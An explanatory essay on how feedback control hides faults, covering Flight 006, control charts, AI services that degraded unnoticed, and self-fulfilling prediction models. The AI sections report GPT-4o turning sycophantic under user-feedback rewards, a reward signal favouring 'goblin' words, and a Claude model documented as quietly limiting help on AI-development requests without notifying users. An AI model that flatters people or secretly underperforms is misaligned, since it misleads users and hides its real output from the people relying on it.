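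| Pair of measurements | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and output | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and control action | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and control action | No, only through the output | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation smaller than about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. The two pairs of variables with a direct causal link therefore appear unrelated, while the one pair without a direct link is almost perfectly correlated.

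Automatic correction hides a fault because the control action is nearly equal and opposite to the disturbance, so the output, which is their sum, is small. In this simulation, the output's standard deviation was about a twenty-third of the disturbance's. The controller always lags slightly, so the output depends mainly on how fast the disturbance is changing, not on how large it is. Kennaway proves that, for a quantity that fluctuates within bounds, level and rate of change are uncorrelated over a long run.

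In a well-heated house, the weather outside affects the temperature indoors, but a year of records may show almost no relation between the two because the boiler burns more fuel on cold days. Someone who had only the indoor and outdoor temperatures might conclude that the weather has no effect on the house. More years of temperature records wouldn't correct the mistake, but the fuel bills would, because they rise in cold weather.

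This matters for automated searches for causes, because many methods of inferring causes from data assume that a causal connection will normally produce a correlation. The usual defence of this assumption, called Faithfulness, is that two causal effects would cancel exactly only by chance. But a feedback controller is designed to produce that cancellation. The correlation between disturbance and output is near zero only if the controller is fast enough to keep up. However, Kennaway finds that output and control action are uncorrelated even when the disturbance varies faster than the controller can respond, because this controller's action is a running total of the output errors.

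### China Airlines Flight 006

On February 19, 1985, a Boeing 747SP was carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles on autopilot. It was at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The engine flamed out about a minute and a half later, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

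With more thrust on the left than on the right, a 747 tends to turn and roll to the right. Pilots are trained to counter this mainly with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail. The autopilot could not use the rudder. It controlled roll only through surfaces on the wings, by turning the control wheel, and it could turn the wheel no further than 22.9 degrees. The flight recorder shows what it did:

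| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right |

The aircraft's bank hardly changed for two and a half minutes, while the autopilot turned the control wheel from its centre to its limit. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in the first three minutes. Once the autopilot could correct no further, the aircraft began to roll to the right.

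One instrument, the airspeed indicator, did show a problem throughout. Airspeed fell from 251 knots just after the flameout to 225 knots at 10:14:33, and the captain concentrated on stopping the slowdown. The autopilot was making it worse, because it countered the lost thrust with the wing controls alone, which made the aircraft slip sideways and added drag. The captain first tried to lower the nose through the autopilot. At 10:14:50 he disconnected it to lower the nose faster, but the aircraft was already banked at 64 degrees.

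The 747 rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. Both pilots became disoriented in cloud and believed their attitude indicators, which show bank and pitch, had failed. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco. The descent tore large pieces off the tail, and two people were seriously injured.

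The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Masking explains the early part of the accident better than the end. At first the bank and heading looked normal, and the clearest sign of the approaching loss of control was the position of the wheel, which the captain was not holding. But from 10:13:58, his attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator he was watching, showed a growing bank to the right for 52 seconds. Boeing's training manual told pilots to trim the rudder after an engine failure until the wheel was roughly centred, which would have required looking at the wheel, and then to disconnect the autopilot.

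The aircraft's condition changed during the flight, but the autopilot's decision rule did not, and the autopilot kept responding as its designers intended. The case resembles the loan officer example only in that a steady output concealed control actions that were changing quickly.

Two years earlier, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, had warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against its effects, so that trends become apparent only once they are beyond control. An operator then has to take over. Operators who have been controlling a process by hand have already built up a picture of its current state, but those who have only been monitoring it must build that picture when something is already wrong. The captain of Flight 006 had no time to do so.

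Bainbridge also pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. The crew had spent most of a ten-hour flight monitoring automatic systems, but the NTSB decided that the evidence did not show that boredom or fatigue had impaired the captain's performance. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor the variables they control for unusual movements, and that they "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse.

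### Charting the control actions

The simplest way to follow that advice is to chart the control action itself. If the ordinary disturbances in the worked example with a broken part are independent, the control action normally varies half as much as the output, so its standard deviation is 0.5 units. After the break it moves toward −2, which is four of its standard deviations from normal, and the chart would probably signal within three points. Since an integral controller's action is proportional to the total of past errors, charting it is much like running a CUSUM chart with no allowance on the output. A lender could chart its officer's overrides in the same way, and the operator of an AI model that recovers from its own errors could chart the recoveries.

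But a control-action chart is not always faster. Tsung simulated four processes, each with the controller that minimises the squared error for its kind of disturbance, and then gave each process a lasting shift of two standard deviations of the disturbance. The limits on every chart gave a false alarm about every 370 points.

| Correlation between successive disturbances | Average points to a signal, output chart | Average points to a signal, control-action chart |
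|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.89 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| −0.89 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 2.9 | 56.2 |

In the first row, where disturbances tend to persist, the controller removes 60% of the shift from the output, and most of the evidence of the shift moves to the control action. In the last row, where disturbances tend to reverse at the next step, the best controller adjusts for an expected reversal. If the shift lasts, this adjustment pushes the output the wrong way and leaves it 20% further from its target than it would be without any control.

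The average of 4.6 points in the second row combines two very different outcomes. The shift there is almost five times the normal standard deviation of the output, so the first point falls outside the limits about 96% of the time. If it falls inside them, the controller has removed most of the shift by the time the next few points arrive, and the chart takes an average of more than 90 further points to signal. In the example run that Tsung plotted, the output chart had still not signaled after 50 points.

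In 2002 Jiang and Tsui made the same comparison and included proportional-integral controllers, which respond to the latest error as well as the running total of errors. These controllers are popular partly because they can handle unplanned disturbances, but this also makes unexpected shifts hard to detect in the output. Jiang and Tsui predict which chart will work better from signal-to-noise ratios, which compare the size of a shift in a charted figure with that figure's normal variation. In the first row of the table, the shift eventually moves the output by 0.9 of its standard deviations and the control action by 2.7 of its own. An engineer needs a good model of the disturbances to calculate these ratios in advance, but Tsung notes that the exact model is usually unknown in practice.

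Control actions also change for harmless reasons. A boiler works harder in January, and a loan officer may override more refusals because of a new policy. Successive control actions also tend to be similar, so the usual limits give the wrong number of false alarms. To correct for this, one could predict each control action from the one before and chart only the prediction errors, but for these four controllers that chart would repeat the output chart and miss the same faults. Tsung shows that the prediction errors are the output errors on a different scale.

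### Charting both together

Because neither chart is reliably better, Tsung recommends using both. This produces more false alarms, since two independent three-sigma charts would together give one about every 185 points instead of every 370. Widening both sets of limits to about 3.2 standard deviations restores the original rate but makes the charts somewhat less sensitive. In the worked example, the chance that the output chart catches the shift at the first point drops from 16% to 11%.

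Another option, Hotelling's T², combines the two figures in a single statistic. It measures how far the pair lies from its usual average, given how the two figures normally vary together. For example, a cold house with the boiler off would stand out on a T² chart, even if the house is sometimes that cold and the boiler is often off. Tsung reports that T² tends to work better when the output and control action are strongly correlated, and that separate charts tend to work better when they are not. A poor estimate of that correlation can make T² worse than the simpler charts, and the true correlation may change over time.

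A signal from T² does not show which of the two figures moved, which may be one reason to keep separate charts even where T² is more sensitive. *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* (Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2020) examines how sudden and gradual disturbances appear in the output and in the control action. It suggests that separate charts may make it easier to understand how a disturbance and the controller each affect the process.

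Small shifts are still hard to detect with either kind of joint chart. If the part in the worked example had only been damaged, raising the disturbance by half a unit, the mean output error would never have exceeded 0.5, and the control action would have settled one standard deviation from its normal level. With limits at 3.2 standard deviations, a chart of the control action would need more than 70 points on average to signal, even if successive control actions were independent. A CUSUM or EWMA chart could signal sooner, but its limits would have to allow for the correlation between successive actions.

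### Alarms on the remaining margin

An alarm can also track how much correction the controller has left. On Flight 006, the wheel had reached about 20 degrees by 10:13:10. An alarm set at 80% of the autopilot's limit, or 18.3 degrees, would have sounded by then, at least 33 seconds before the wheel reached its limit and at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

This remedy requires only the controller's limit, not a reference period or a model of the disturbances. A lender whose loan officer has time to review at most 100 refusals a day could similarly ask for an investigation when the number passes 80. However, a margin alarm does not detect a fault that the controller can handle easily. If the officer's overrides rise from 20 a day to 60 and stay there, the alarm does not go off, although the screener has changed. A sudden fault can also use up the margin before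 anyone can respond.

Each added alarm draws attention away from the others. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights will confuse operators, and asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. The captain of Flight 006 missed a bank of more than 45 degrees shown on an instrument right beside the one he was watching, so another light might not have helped him. An audible alarm might have, and Bainbridge preferred audible alarms for rare faults.

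### A small known push

The remaining method, active fault diagnosis, is to disturb the process on purpose. An engineer adds a small known signal to the control action and checks whether the output responds as it should. This can reveal a sticking valve or a weakened catalyst when the process needs so little correction that both charts look normal.

The signal has to be one the controller does not cancel. In the worked example, a constant signal would fade from the output just as the broken part's effect did. A signal that alternates up and down from one point to the next changes too quickly for the controller to cancel, and the output swings about a third more than it would without the controller.

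Suppose the test normally makes the output alternate between 0.2 standard deviations above and below its average. That is too small to notice on a chart, and it increases the output's standard deviation by only about 2%. But the engineer must average over many points to separate the response from the noise. At three standard errors, the engineer needs about 225 points to show that the response has disappeared and about 900 to show that it has halved. A push twice as large would need only a quarter as many points but would increase the output's standard deviation by about 8%.

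Kennaway describes a related test, in which an experimenter pushes on something that ought to affect the output. If the output barely moves, something else is probably compensating, and the experimenter looks for a variable that moves in the opposite direction. That variable may be the control action of a controller that nobody knew about. The push must be small and slow enough for the controller to cancel. In the loan example, an auditor might make the screener slightly stricter for a week, see that final approvals stay at 60%, and so discover the officer's overrides.

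Both tests disturb a process that may be healthy, and some of the applicants in the auditor's test would be real people. An alternating signal detects only faults that change how the process responds to its controls. On Flight 006, small test movements of the control wheel would have shown the wing surfaces working much as usual until the wheel reached its limit.

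## Have AI services changed without their own metrics showing it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their AI services getting worse while the company's own measurements looked normal or even favourable. Those measurements were mostly test scores, user ratings and usage figures rather than control charts, but the companies used them for the same purpose, to detect unwanted changes. In most cases, users noticed the problem first.

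### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

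OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

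Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6:

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4
0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

If the primary signal has only 60% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 7.2 against 6.8, and training starts to favour it. So two changes that each cut the primary signal's weight by 20 percentage points could look harmless when engineers test them separately but do damage together.

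Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, as well as safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. It did not track sycophancy in any of the tests it used to decide on a release. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the update.

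The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-ups, which training had already rewarded. A lender would have the same problem if it tuned its loan screener to please applicants and then judged the screener by an applicant survey. People like being approved, so the survey score would rise even if the loans were unsound. Users also rate answers early, so someone may enjoy praise for a weak business plan, rate it well, and regret it a month later. In its first post, OpenAI blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback.

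The ratings could move in a direction that everyone took for improvement, so this was not strictly a silent change.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The case is weaker evidence for trusting testers in general, because it doesn't show how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, but neither post includes a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become.

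### Three faults in one summer

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The faults arose between the user's request and the reply, so the same models gave worse answers without any retraining.

The first fault began on August 5, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers the company was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). This made the answers worse. On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced load between servers misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

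The fault reached more people than those percentages suggest. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each message were routed independently, even the initial rate of 0.8% would give someone who sent 45 messages about a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. But the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so some people had a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. The error was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

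The second fault came from a misconfiguration on August 25. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then choosing one. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two models for about three days and a third for eight, until Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

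A workaround had been hiding the third fault for months. Claude is too large for a single chip, so several chips must work together to find the most probable token. In December 2024 Anthropic found that this token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. Engineers wrote a workaround, then in late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround because they believed they no longer needed it.

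But the workaround had also been compensating for a second bug, as the loan officer's overrides compensate for a faulty screener, and nobody knew this until the workaround was gone. The bug was in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The bug was also hard to catch. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model, and users' reports about Opus 3 were consistent with it. The company could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic gives the share of affected requests only for the routing error, so the relative size of the three faults is unknown.

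Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the degradation, including that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a test checks only whether the finished program works, a model that makes a mistake and corrects it scores the same as one that makes no mistakes. Users who watch the model work, and who wait and pay for the extra steps, may notice the difference.

Noise can also hide a change. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right on the right servers but only 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong servers, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 fresh questions, chance alone has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which would hide the fall. Detecting it at three standard errors would take more than 560,000 questions. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the expected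 score would fall by 3.2 points, which is still within three-sigma limits for the 1,000-question test.

A larger test would not help if its questions never passed through the faulty router. Anthropic already ran regular evaluations, but after the incident it promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers, to catch such errors.

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. The reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic deployed its first fix for the routing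 error on September 4, thirty days after the error began. It announced on September 12, in the incident notice *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code returned in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, attributes them to three changes in the product. The company had not changed the models or the API, which other developers use to send requests to the models, so a developer who replayed the same questions through the API every day that spring would probably have found nothing wrong.

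The first change was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because on high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. The loss was therefore visible in the company's metrics, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. A notice inside the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7.

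The second was a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made each edit to a program. On March 26, Anthropic released a feature meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software also discarded it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less memory of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

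The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several layers of testing. It affected only sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Some users separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast. Anthropic believes this was an indirect sign of the bug, because discarding the reasoning also made requests take more computing to process. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

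The third change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that accompanies a user's requests. The models were to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing instructions from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

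A single falling score is weak evidence, because with enough tests some score will fall by chance. Anthropic does not say how many tests it ran or how much this score usually varies. The score fell for both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, the 3% drop is the only measured loss in the account, and it concerns the change that lasted just four days.

Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, published in Fortune on April 14. By then Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the second, but had not yet made the third. Anyone who tested Claude Code that day could have concluded that users had imagined the problems.

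### A habit nobody was counting

The same month, OpenAI made a comparable disclosure about a much more harmless change. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models came to use metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often. No test score fell and no training metric jumped. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the model's answers asked colleagues to include the word in the investigation. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

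The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later. Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT. One of the reward signals used to train the personality favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the sets of training problems that OpenAI examined, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

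As with GPT-4o, part of OpenAI's own scoring rated the answers with the fault higher. The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks later training helped spread it by reusing some of the model's own answers as examples to imitate. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and developed the habit too. Staff noticed it as soon as they tested that model on programming tasks, and added an instruction to suppress it.

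Counting a word is one of the easiest measurements to make, and OpenAI had all the data it needed from the first day, but it had no reason to count that particular word.

### Updates, faults and settings

These cases differ in what the company changed and whether it meant to.

| What users received | Kind of change | Time until the company reversed or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery from GPT-4o | Deliberate update, unintended effect | About 5 days |
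| Goblins in ChatGPT | Deliberate updates, unintended effect | At least 4 months |
| Answers from the wrong servers | Accidental change of routing | 30 to 42 days on Anthropic's own platforms |
| Stray words and symbols | Accidental fault | Up to 8 days |
| Wrongly chosen tokens | Accidental fault | About 10 to 18 days |
| Less thinking by default | Deliberate change of a setting | 34 days |
| Lost reasoning | Accidental fault | 15 days |
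| Shorter replies, worse code | Deliberate change of instructions, unintended effect | 4 days |

Only the first two involved a newly trained model. In the other six, the model's answers changed although its name and training stayed the same, so a version number is a poor guarantee of constant behaviour.

Companies can also find deliberate changes more easily than accidental ones. With a deliberate update, the company knows the date and can compare behaviour before and after, if it measures the right thing. An accidental fault has no announced date, so someone must first suspect that it exists. A routing error may leave most requests untouched, so an engineer who tries to reproduce a complaint can easily reach a server that works correctly.

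Companies sometimes make a service less helpful on purpose without telling the people affected. Willison, a software developer and blogger, pointed out that the documentation released with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 said the model would limit its effectiveness on requests aimed at developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, the company made the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Anthropic knew about the change, so its metrics had not failed, but a user who received a weaker answer could not have known whether the policy or a fault had caused it.

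### Complaints without a single cause

User complaints led to most of these discoveries, but complaints do not always lead to a discovery. In autumn 2025, programmers increasingly complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had become worse. Tibo (2025) reports for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither staff's own use nor the main product metrics gave immediate evidence of a decline. The team moved all internal users to the same setup as the public, removed more than 60 optional features from the software, and assigned a group of engineers to spend a week proposing causes and checking them one by one.

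They found no single large problem. By testing each type of hardware separately and checking which conditions were associated with users leaving, they discovered that some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Codex summarises long conversations to free up space, and it was doing so in a growing share of sessions. Tests confirmed that accuracy fell with each summary. They ruled out other possible causes, including two months of changes to the prompt.

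Changes in how people used Codex may be part of the explanation. Users were connecting it to more outside tools, while the team's tests favoured simpler setups. The service could therefore seem to get worse as they asked more of it.

One finding concerned latency, the delay in handling requests. The team's figures accurately showed that latency had improved, but users said that tasks were taking much longer. In some of the sessions they reported, the model was retrying slow steps and allowing more time at each attempt, so a task could take longer overall even if each request was fast.

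*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that several users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research in November 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while serving them, but that it had limited some research skills when training Claude Fable 5.2. The complaints may reflect that limit, excessive caution or ordinary mistakes. Telling these apart would require comparing versions of Claude on the same tasks.

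### A test made only of prime numbers

Researchers outside the companies attempted such a comparison in 2023, when many users believed GPT-4 had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave identical questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The most striking result in the first version of the paper was the change in GPT-4's accuracy when asked whether 500 numbers were prime. It fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

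All 500 numbers were prime, however. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a model could score nearly 100% by always answering "prime" and nearly zero by always answering "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Neither model had ever been good at the task, so in their view the test had measured a change in answering habit rather than a loss of ability.

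Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" to 98.7% of the questions, which confirms its shift toward that answer. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction had raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June.

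The fall from 84% is weaker evidence of lost ability than it seems, because a simple shortcut could have produced the March score. The revised test drew its composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts like this one, which may explain why the March version did so badly on their numbers.

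The March version may have done more than look at last digits. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning on eight numbers and judged it mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to a similar example by pointing out that the model had listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. In slides from October 2023, after the revision, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence that the model had lost capability, only that its behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts.

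This distinction is of limited help to someone who relies on the service. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that a program built on GPT-4 can break when the model's behavior changes, even if a different prompt would restore the old ability. In another of the paper's tests, GPT-4 had to count the numbers in a short range that had a certain arithmetical property, and 67.6% of its final answers differed between March and June.

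In the same study, one model's accuracy on the revised prime test fell 33 points while the other's rose 27, so the average across the two fell only from 66.8% to 63.7%.

### The cases nobody publishes

Each of the company accounts exists because someone noticed a problem and the company investigated it and decided to publish. The accounts show that such changes happen, but not how often unnoticed ones occur, because the same accounts would exist whether the companies had missed no other changes or thousands. To estimate that rate, a company would have to pick past releases at random and compare the versions before and after each one on a wide range of cases.

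Selection also affects the delays in the table, because a fault gets an end date only when someone finds it. The longest-running faults are therefore the least likely to appear. Anthropic's routing error ran at a low level for 24 days before an unrelated change made it up to twenty times as common. Without that change, the company might have taken much longer to find it.

The published cases probably also overrepresent changes that users can see. Users easily notice a Thai word in an English sentence, and a programmer whose code stops working can compare it with last week's result and complain in public. A rejected loan applicant usually sees only one decision, and cannot compare it with an earlier one or know how the screener treated anyone else.

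## What if the decisions determine which outcomes are recorded?

A lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so its default rate, the share of approved loans that go bad, leaves out the applicants it refused who would have repaid.

Selective recording occurs when a decision determines whether an outcome enters the data at all. In a related problem, outcome feedback, the decision changes the outcome itself, as when a doctor treats a patient because a model predicted a bad outcome. Either problem can keep a control chart stable while decisions get worse.

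### Loans that nobody made

Suppose that 770 of the day's 1,000 applicants would repay a loan. The old screener approves 600 people, 30 of whom default, so it refuses 200 people who would have repaid. A new version refuses another 100 people, only five of whom would have defaulted.

| | Approved | Defaulted | Default rate | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 600 | 30 | 5% | 200 |
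| New version, same applicants | 500 | 25 | 5% | 295 |
| Stricter version, better applicants | 600 | 30 | 5% | 290 |

The new version rejects 95 more good applicants a day, and the default rate doesn't change. A chart of the approval rate would show the change, because 50% is well below the lower limit of 55.4%.

Charting both figures gives the lender more protection, but not enough. With 600 approvals and 30 defaults, 570 good applicants have received loans. If 770 good applicants applied, the screener refused 200 of them, though they could be a different 200 from before. But the lender doesn't know how many good applicants there are. In the last row of the table, an economic recovery has raised the number to 860, and a stricter rule has taken effect at the same time. Both charts stay flat while wrongful refusals rise by 90 a day. The old rule would probably have approved more people or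 had fewer defaults, so someone who knew that the applicants had improved could see the flat charts as a sign of change.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that medicine has long had a version of this problem. Patients who test positive for a disease may then have a biopsy, while those who test negative often do not, so missed cases go uncounted. Statisticians call this verification bias and have studied it since at least 1983.

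Refusing a loan may also change what happens to the applicant. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) write in *Actions Have Consequences* that a loan may keep a business solvent, and that a business refused one may be more likely to go bankrupt. A lender that followed up on its refusals might then count the bankruptcy as proof that it was right to refuse.

### Predictions that come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predictions. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours also respond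 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

To illustrate the effect on the model's measured performance, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Suppose also that radiotherapy does nothing for the first group but raises survival in the second from 20% to 40%.

| | Before the model | After the model |
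|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct predictions | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A prediction counts as correct here if a patient with a slow-growing tumour survives or one with a fast-growing tumour dies. The AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two outcomes, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. With only two groups, it is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours (60 of 80 after the change) and the share of deaths that were among people with fast-growing ones (80 of 120). Accuracy and the AUC both improve after the change, even though twenty more people die within six months.

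Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under fairly simple conditions. The model uses one yes-or-no feature to predict one yes-or-no outcome, and there is one treatment. Before deployment, the hospital treats either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the predicted outcome is good, such as survival, and the treatment never makes it less likely, the AUC cannot fall, however accurate the model was on past data.

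The explanation is that deployment changes treatment for only one of the two groups, and the AUC rises when the gap between them widens. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the gap widens because patients with a poor prognosis do worse. If it used to treat no one, the gap widens because patients with a good prognosis do better. The same rise in AUC can therefore mean harm or benefit:

| Patients who get treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
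|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated treatments that helped on average and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They offer the table for working out afterwards whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper trial. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

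### Calibration before and after

Calibration is a different standard. A model is well calibrated if 40% of the patients to whom it assigns a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration chart would reveal the problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Survival in each group matched the prediction before deployment and still matches it, so survival has not changed. Either the hospital treats the same patients as before, or the change in treatment made no difference. If using the model had improved survival, some of its predictions would now be wrong.

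The argument covers only the outcome the model predicts. Suppose the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from people with slow-growing tumours instead. Their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained well calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. A model can also be useful without affecting treatment, for example if a hospital uses it to plan how many beds it needs.

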